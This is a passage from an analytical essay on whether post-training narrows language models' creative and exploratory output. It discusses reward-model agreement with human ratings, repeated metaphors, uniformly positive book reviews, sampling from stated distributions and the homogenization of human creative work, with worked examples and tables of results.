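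Nathan Lambert, who has helped train the Olmo models, agrees with part of this diagnosis. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that post-training flattens a model's voice because it averages many people's preferences and balances style against goals that are easier to measure. The people who write or rate training examples are often paid per item, so they have a reason to pass over complex prose that takes longer to read. He accepts that base models show great writing is possible, but calls it "still far from reliable".

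Lambert also thinks that most ChatGPT users want to take in information quickly, and that literary prose would make the model worse for most of his own purposes. This reply is convincing for a user who reads only one answer. In the invented example, that user gets an average score of 4 from the base model and 7 from the tuned one, and the base model's rare stories above 10 barely affect what they can expect.

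Even a patient reader would struggle to use the base model's advantage. If each story takes five minutes to read, finding one from the base model that scores above 10 would take about 62 hours on average. With the tuned model, it would take more than a year of reading without a break. An automatic judge could do the reading, if its errors were small enough and it didn't mark down unusual work.

Unlike someone chatting with an assistant, an editor who wants one outstanding story to publish has to search for it only once, and thousands of people can then read it. A model that usually writes badly but occasionally writes brilliantly could be more useful to that editor than one that is always good, so losing the best stories would matter even if most users never noticed.

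## Whether a creative request has a best response

Premise 3 of the quality-control argument is that an assistant should give the best response it can to each request. This assumes that each request has a best response, meaning one the reader would rank at least as high as every alternative, but whether one exists depends on the request.

The question "What is 347 times 28?" has one correct answer, 9,716, which every reader should want. A model that gives any other answer is making a mistake.

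"Suggest a name for a baby girl" can have many equally good answers. A parent with no strong views might be just as happy with Clara, Ruth or Maya, and so loses nothing if a model always suggests Clara. But premise 3 gives no reason to favour Clara either. A name's value can also depend on how many other people get it. If 100,000 parents took the same suggestion, any who wanted an unusual name would be worse off.

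The ranking of responses to "Tell me a joke" depends on the reader's taste, since some people like puns and others can't stand them. Each reader may have a favourite joke, but "the best joke" has no clear meaning until someone says whose taste counts.

A poem can be harder still, because even one reader may have no complete ranking. Suppose a reader can't decide between a strange, original poem and a graceful, familiar one. If the two were exactly equal, fixing one weak word in the strange poem would make it better than the other. Often the reader still can't decide, which suggests the poems were never equal and the reader's standards don't fit on one scale. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Some reply that the reader does have a ranking but hasn't worked it out.

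Scores make the problem easier to see. Suppose poem A gets 9 for originality and 4 for pleasantness, poem B gets 5 and 8, and poem C gets 4 and 3. If originality has a weight of $w$ and pleasantness has a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 4 + 5w, \qquad B = 8 - 3w, \qquad C = 3 + w.$$

A scores higher if $w$ is above 0.5, and B scores higher if it is below. A reader with no fixed weight therefore has no best poem. But C scores lower than both at every weight from 0 to 1, so the reader can rule it out without choosing between A and B. West and Potts's poetry contests showed a similar split between originality and pleasantness.

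### Sorting requests by the variety they need

Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight categories, based on which differences between responses would matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should always get the same answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty good answers. A mathematics problem has one answer but several ways to reach it. The other categories are random choices such as dice rolls, design problems, encyclopedia questions, creative writing, and advice or opinions. The boundaries are not always clear, since the question about the largest country has two defensible answers: Mexico has the most people and Argentina has the most land.

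Jain and colleagues tested the categories on 22 people, who judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Half used their own judgement and half used the definition for the category. The two groups' majority verdicts were closely correlated (0.90). Individuals agreed with one another 99% of the time on questions with a single answer but only 74% of the time on creative writing. So even before judging which of two stories is better, people can disagree about whether the stories differ meaningfully.

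The researchers then had models identify the category of a request and vary only what that category called for, such as the method for a mathematics problem or the tone and structure of a story. On questions with one correct answer, general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers in five attempts. With the category-specific instructions, all three commercial models consistently gave one answer. Demanding variety for every request can therefore be as mistaken as always demanding the single best response.

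The specific instructions increased the variety of GPT-4o's responses with almost no loss of quality, as measured by judge models with a checklist for each prompt. The trade-off was large when measured with a general reward model and a count of different words. The checklist result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the scores ran only from 1 to 5, so a competent poem and a very good one could get the same score. The judges also looked for the same kinds of variety that the instructions had requested. Open models lost more quality, perhaps because they put only about half of the prompts in the right category.

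### What averaging does to taste

Developers usually train one model for everyone, so they have to combine the preferences of many people. An invented case shows what can go wrong. Half of the readers like dark stories and half like light ones, and they score three stories out of 10:

| Story | Readers who like dark stories | Readers who like light stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 9 | 3 | 6 |
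| Light | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Bland | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The bland story has the highest average score but is nobody's favourite. If the three stories start out equally likely and the average score is the reward, reward tilting with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the bland one about 99% of the probability. The training has worked as intended, but every reader now almost always gets a story 2.5 points below their favourite.

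The bland story has the highest average score only if readers are fairly evenly divided. If a share $p$ of readers like dark stories, the dark story's average is $3 + 6p$, which exceeds 6.5 once $p$ is above 58%. The model would then learn to write dark stories, and the minority would keep getting stories they score at 3.

The effect is also weaker when raters choose between two stories instead of scoring each one. Readers split evenly between the dark story and the bland one, so a simple vote count is a tie. If larger differences in score make readers choose more consistently, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the bland story wins about 52% of the time. Typicality bias could add to this small advantage if the bland story is also more familiar.

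Real readers can disagree this much about writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When readers compared the quality of passages by humans and by prompted models, kappa was 0.41 among trained writers and only 0.08 among general readers. Some general readers may have been careless, but as a group they favoured the AI passages, so their choices weren't pure guesswork. When readers agree this little, their average preference is almost no help in predicting what a particular reader will like.

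### Ratings of open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of ratings in *Artificial Hivemind*. They started with 37,426 short requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and used a later model to pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers. When people checked 100 of these, a majority agreed that 89 were open-ended. The checkers also estimated how many reasonable answers each request had. About 35% of their estimates were "more than 20" and 19% were "fewer than 3", and some requests received both.

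For 50 of the requests, the researchers chose 15 responses that differed from one another and had 25 people rate each one from 1 to 5. They then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and from judge models. The table shows the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the rankings were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated. The ranges cover several ways of selecting the responses.

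| Responses | Reward models | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, chosen within each request | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, chosen across all requests | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| The 60 with the most disagreement | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.33 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges match human ratings less well when answers are about equally good or when raters disagree. They worry that a reward model will give equally good answers very different scores, so that training treats one as clearly better.

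The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If individual ratings vary by about one point, an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. Much of the order among responses with nearly the same average is therefore chance, and even an ideal judge would have a low correlation. A low correlation also doesn't show that the reward scores were far apart. The result for disputed answers depends on how the researchers measured disagreement, and by one measure the reward models did about as well on those answers as on the full set. The low correlation for the full set is a more basic problem, because those responses included real differences in quality.

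*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests whether reward models can pick the better of two creative texts when the difference between them is more than noise. It uses 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained raters agreed which text was better. Standard reward models chose the better text 52.7% of the time and judge models 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65%, and the best reached 81.8% in English.

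These results show that trained raters can agree on which of two competent texts is better, so creative quality is not wholly a matter of taste. But a standard reward model often can't detect the difference. If training magnifies that model's scores, much of the narrowing among competent texts will have little to do with quality.

### When one answer dominates

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its evidence of repetition. Two of Alibaba's models, asked for a motto, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

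Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%). Many other images appeared less often. They dispute that the responses form two groups, but not that the river dominates.

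They also argue that the original study overstated how similar responses are in general, because it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Two answers that express different ideas about the same subject typically have a similarity of about 0.7, close to the 0.8 that the study treated as convergence. But pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so sharing a subject doesn't explain all of the repetition.

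If the river were the best metaphor for time, its dominance in assistants' responses would be quality control, but neither study tested whether it is. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. Even a reliable human sample would show only how common the metaphor is, and readers may be tired of it because it is common.

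### Book reviews that are always positive

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, studied a request for which narrow output is hard to defend. They took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had models write up to ten reviews of the same books. A classifier then labelled each review as positive or negative. These are the shares of books whose average was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which in effect means that every review was positive:

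| Source of the reviews | Share of books |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, tuned by imitation from Llama 2 | 44.7% |
| Llama 2, Meta's tuned version | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The researchers had already discarded model reviews that seemed incoherent, so incoherent text can't explain the base model's wider range. The models are old and the classifier makes some mistakes, but classification errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

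A review doesn't have to be positive to be good. A good review of a bad book says what is wrong with it, and if a model praises every book, readers can't use its reviews to tell good books from bad ones. The model may know little about the book, but that is as much a reason not to invent praise as not to invent complaints. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models learned people's general preference for positive text during post-training. That preference would be harmless in a greeting, but it makes a review less useful.

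Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 100 easy programming problems, where narrowing is much easier to defend. The models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and they generally ran faster and used less memory. Even among correct programs, the models used a narrower range of algorithms. Losing the missing algorithms was quality control if they were slower, but it brought no benefit if they were just as good. Wu and colleagues warn that many companies using similar code could end up with the same security flaws.

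### The case for a sensible default

A defender can accept that many creative requests have no best response and still insist that some responses are bad. Poem C was worse than A and B on both standards. Many base-model stories are probably like C, since Karouzos and colleagues' judge almost always preferred the tuned models' stories. Removing bad stories is justified even if nobody can say which of the rest is best.

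This argument applies to any response that has an alternative at least as good for every reader and by every standard, and better for some. It doesn't apply to the dark story or the light one, because each is the favourite of half the readers. It therefore supports targeted suppression but gives no reason to narrow the output further.

A better defence of further narrowing is that when a user just asks for a story, the assistant has to write one without knowing which kind of reader they are. The bland story is worth 6.5 to both kinds, while a random choice between the dark and light ones is worth 6 on average and only 3 to half of the readers. The bland story is therefore the sensible choice for a user who reads one story and gives no hint of their taste.

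But this depends on the numbers. If the bland story scored 5.5, picking at random would be better on average. An assistant that could guess a reader's taste correctly more than 58% of the time would also beat the bland default, and it might learn enough from earlier conversations to do so. *GRAVITY* (2025) presents a model that wrote book descriptions to suit each reader's interests, values and personality. Its win rate was 4.5% higher than the strongest alternative's, and its descriptions were more successful for most kinds of fiction than for non-fiction.

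The defence also doesn't apply when several responses are equally good. Parents gain nothing when an assistant suggests the same baby name to all of them. A sensible default can be less repetitive than current ones. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it wrote, its stories became about a quarter more varied, while its win rate against the base model fell by only about 4 percentage points.

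The defender's other reply is that users can specify the kind of story they want. Asking for a dark story raises the first group's score from 6.5 to 9 and takes only a few words. If everyone did this, the bland default would hardly matter.

Experiments suggest that such instructions help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and nobody rated the quality. In the book-review study, asking Meta's tuned Llama 2 to write as a particular person reduced the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%. For GPT-4, the same instruction reduced it only from 100% to 97.6%.

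Stating a preference works best for people who already know what they want. Someone who disliked a novel can ask for a critical review, but someone deciding whether to read it can't specify the verdict, because that is what they want to learn.

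## Exploratory requests, where the value lies in the set

People who ask for brainstormed ideas, possible explanations or alternative drafts usually want several answers to compare or test, so the value of each answer depends on the others.

Suppose a shop's online sales have fallen and the owner wants possible causes to check. There is a 40% chance that the payment page is broken, a 30% chance that a rival has cut prices, a 20% chance that the shop has dropped in search rankings, and a 10% chance of something else. The best single answer is the payment page, but an assistant that gives that answer three times has only a 40% chance of including the real cause, compared with 90% if it gives each of the three named causes once.

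If cause $i$ has probability $w_i$ and a model names it with probability $q_i$, the expected coverage of $n$ separate answers is

$$\sum_i w_i\big[1-(1-q_i)^n\big].$$

A narrow model might name the payment page 90% of the time and the other two causes 5% of the time each. An even model might name each of the three a third of the time. Their expected coverage is:

| Answers | Narrow model | Even model |
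|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 88.4% |

The narrow model is better for an owner who reads one answer and worse for one who reads two or more. Even then, tests that score each answer separately would favour it. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern's website, criticises existing benchmarks for not penalising repetition. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on when variety is desirable, treats convergence as the main way to fail at brainstorming and creative writing. Repeated attempts at a mathematical proof also help only if they follow different paths, as *Forty Shades of Blue* notes.

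### When a spread is the correct answer

Some requests call for a particular distribution of answers. West and Potts asked models for a random number from 0 to 10. Any single answer of 7 was valid, so the tuned models' preference for 7 is a fault only across many responses. It was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, and people tend to favour it too.

Being predictable costs more in a game. West and Potts had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. They also ran 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models:

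| Player | Hide-and-seek | Rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | +71.4 | 0 |
| Base model | +51.0 | −15.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | +6.2 | −21.3 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −38.0 | −50.1 |

The program found Llama-Instruct in 69% of rounds and the base model in 24.5%. No hiding place was better than another, so quality control can't justify the tuned model choosing some more often than others. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

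An opponent that can see a model's probabilities is a worst case. An assistant could also use ordinary software to pick a move at random. West and Potts add that poor play may be good for safety, since such games often involve competition and deception. The results still contradict premise 3, because the best strategy is to vary the response.

Asking for several numbers at once produced a more even spread. In lists of ten, the numbers from some of the larger tuned models were closer to uniform overall than the base model's. But the tuned models' most common result was a list with no repeats, which occurs in only about one in 650 random lists. The base models' lists typically had three repeats, as random lists do.

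*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a sharper contrast. GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked in a single call for a list of examples or for the probabilities themselves, it came close to the target. Across five such tasks, the share of probability in the wrong place averaged 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for either kind of single call.

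Post-training seems to cause much of this problem. In three families of open models, the average error was about 0.2 for the base versions and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Even the base models all failed on the two most complicated targets.

This matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents. In the same study, GPT-4o played people with specified backgrounds and answered each question 50 times. For 57% of person-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Asking once for the whole population's distribution of answers reduced the error against real survey results from 0.46 to 0.22.

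More variety isn't always better on these tasks. A model that gave A and B equally often would be more varied than the 70/30 target but still wrong. *Sample What You Say* (2026) therefore argues that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a stated distribution.

### Similar work from many users

The answers an assistant gives different people also form a set, even if each person reads only one. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. One group wrote without help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

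Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings, which included potential as a book, by 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in similarity among stories written without AI.

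Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who stops using the tool may produce a weaker story and will barely affect the variety of stories as a whole, so each writer has a reason to keep using it.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) looked for the same effect outside fiction. They analysed ideas from 33 people, who suggested improvements to toys and puzzles and imagined the consequences of events such as gravity becoming very weak. Each person did half the tasks with ChatGPT and half with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with suggestions such as "Turn it upside down".

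With ChatGPT, people had about 15% more ideas, and their ideas covered 27% more categories. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool. Across the group, though, ideas were closer to the average with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24, versus 0.28 with the cards). Anderson and colleagues suggest that people notice when their own ideas repeat but can't see the ideas others get from ChatGPT. The cards were also the same for everyone, but each person had to work out how to apply them, which allowed more individual differences.

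The study was small, the group difference only just reached statistical significance, and nobody rated the ideas' quality. More recent evidence supports the study's finding. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people's work was more alike when they used AI. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as $d = 0.334$. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a piece made with AI would score higher on similarity than one made without it about 59% of the time. With an average this small, there could be little or no effect in some settings.

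Most of this research compares AI help with no AI help, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. According to Anderson and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with help from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, and only InstructGPT, the tuned model, made the essays more alike. But people may have used fewer of GPT-3's suggestions because those suggestions were worse, in which case the greater variety of the GPT-3 essays would partly reflect less help.

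Using different assistants doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling exactly the same joke about coffee. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger comparison by Wenger and Kenett, in which 22 chatbots' answers to creativity tests were more alike than those of 102 people. Increasing the randomness of the chatbots' output produced nonsense. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that better prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remain similar.

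### Asking for several answers at once

A defender of narrow output can reply that one response can still contain many options. Tuned models already cover several views in one answer to a contested question, and a user who wants ten ideas can ask for ten. Variety across samples matters much less if one good list can provide the same range of options.

Asking for several answers at once works very well for simple questions with a known set of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* measured the share of valid answers that one prompt produced. For Llama 8B, the share rose from 6% with one answer to 48% with up to ten and 92% with up to 100. Since one answer covered about 6%, ten different answers could have covered at most about 61%, which means repeats and errors took up few places in the lists of ten.

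Creative work is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt from each of several tuned models in three ways: one at a time, in lists of five, and in lists of five with a probability for each item. They call the last method *verbalized sampling*. The idea is that the most likely single joke is always the same joke, but the most likely list of jokes contains several different ones. The results were as follows:

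| Task and measure | One at a time | Lists of five | Lists with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, semantic diversity (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, semantic diversity (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, semantic diversity (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

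Human raters judged how different the two responses in each pair seemed. Asking for an ordinary list made jokes much more varied but made almost no difference to stories, while asking for probabilities made both more varied.

A different request can therefore recover much of the variety that post-training appears to remove, which weakens the claim that narrow output destroys variety. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model had 23.8% of its base model's diversity when it wrote one poem at a time and 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

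However, both kinds of list lowered the average quality score from a judge model, especially for smaller models, and quality fell further when the lists were too long. Larger models avoided this loss when they reasoned first or were asked for further lists in the same conversation.

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, gave Qwen3 models school mathematics problems and compared separate attempts with lists of several solutions in one response. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct calculation steps rose from 34.7% in separate attempts to 64.1% in lists, while accuracy barely changed (91% to 90%). One reasoning model's accuracy fell from 89% to 73%.

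The lists were also short, averaging two to four solutions, which favors them in the comparison because a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. Asking the 8-billion-parameter model for one new solution at a time, with the earlier ones visible, produced almost five solutions and an even higher share of distinct steps (79.8%), with no loss of accuracy. The same method cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94% to 73%, so it isn't reliable either.

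Different readers can all receive the same varied list. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered a menu of several. The effective number of different images was 6.23 with the menus included, but only 1.86 among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor. 26 of the 37 images never appeared in those 617 responses. This supports the defender, because the menus contained ideas that the single answers left out.

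But the menus resembled one another. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers appeared 363 times in all. Only about 92 of the single-metaphor responses used anything other than a river, so most of those appearances must have been in the menus, which included about two of the three on average. A poet who receives a menu gets a real choice, but many other poets are choosing from nearly the same images.

Lists have practical limits too. One response can easily hold ten slogans, but perhaps not ten full drafts of a report. Users also have to know to ask for more, and asking may not help. One participant in Anderson and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT "repeated half" when asked for more ideas.

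### Why a varied set still needs quality control

Bad answers waste time in exploration too, because users have to read every bad hypothesis and may also test the plausible but false ones.

Suppose a base model names each of the shop's three likely causes 10% of the time and writes something useless the other 70%. Three answers then cover 24% of the possibilities on average, about half the narrow model's 47%. The base model catches up at eleven answers, similar to the earlier crossover in distinct good answers, but by then the owner has read about eight useless ones.

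Whether an answer is useless depends on the task. "Turn it upside down" would be a poor answer to a question about falling sales, but on an Oblique Strategies card it can start a useful line of thought. Some people in Anderson and colleagues' study found the cards rewarding, while others thought they had little to do with the task.

Exploration also requires a filter that removes useless text rather than one that looks for the best response. Removing only the base model's useless text would leave each cause with a probability of one third, as in the even model from the start of the example. Coverage from three answers would rise from 24% to 63%. Training that then raised the payment page's probability to 90% would reduce coverage to 47%. An owner who has already checked the payment page gains more from reading about the drop in search rankings, the least likely of the three named causes,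 than from seeing the best answer again.
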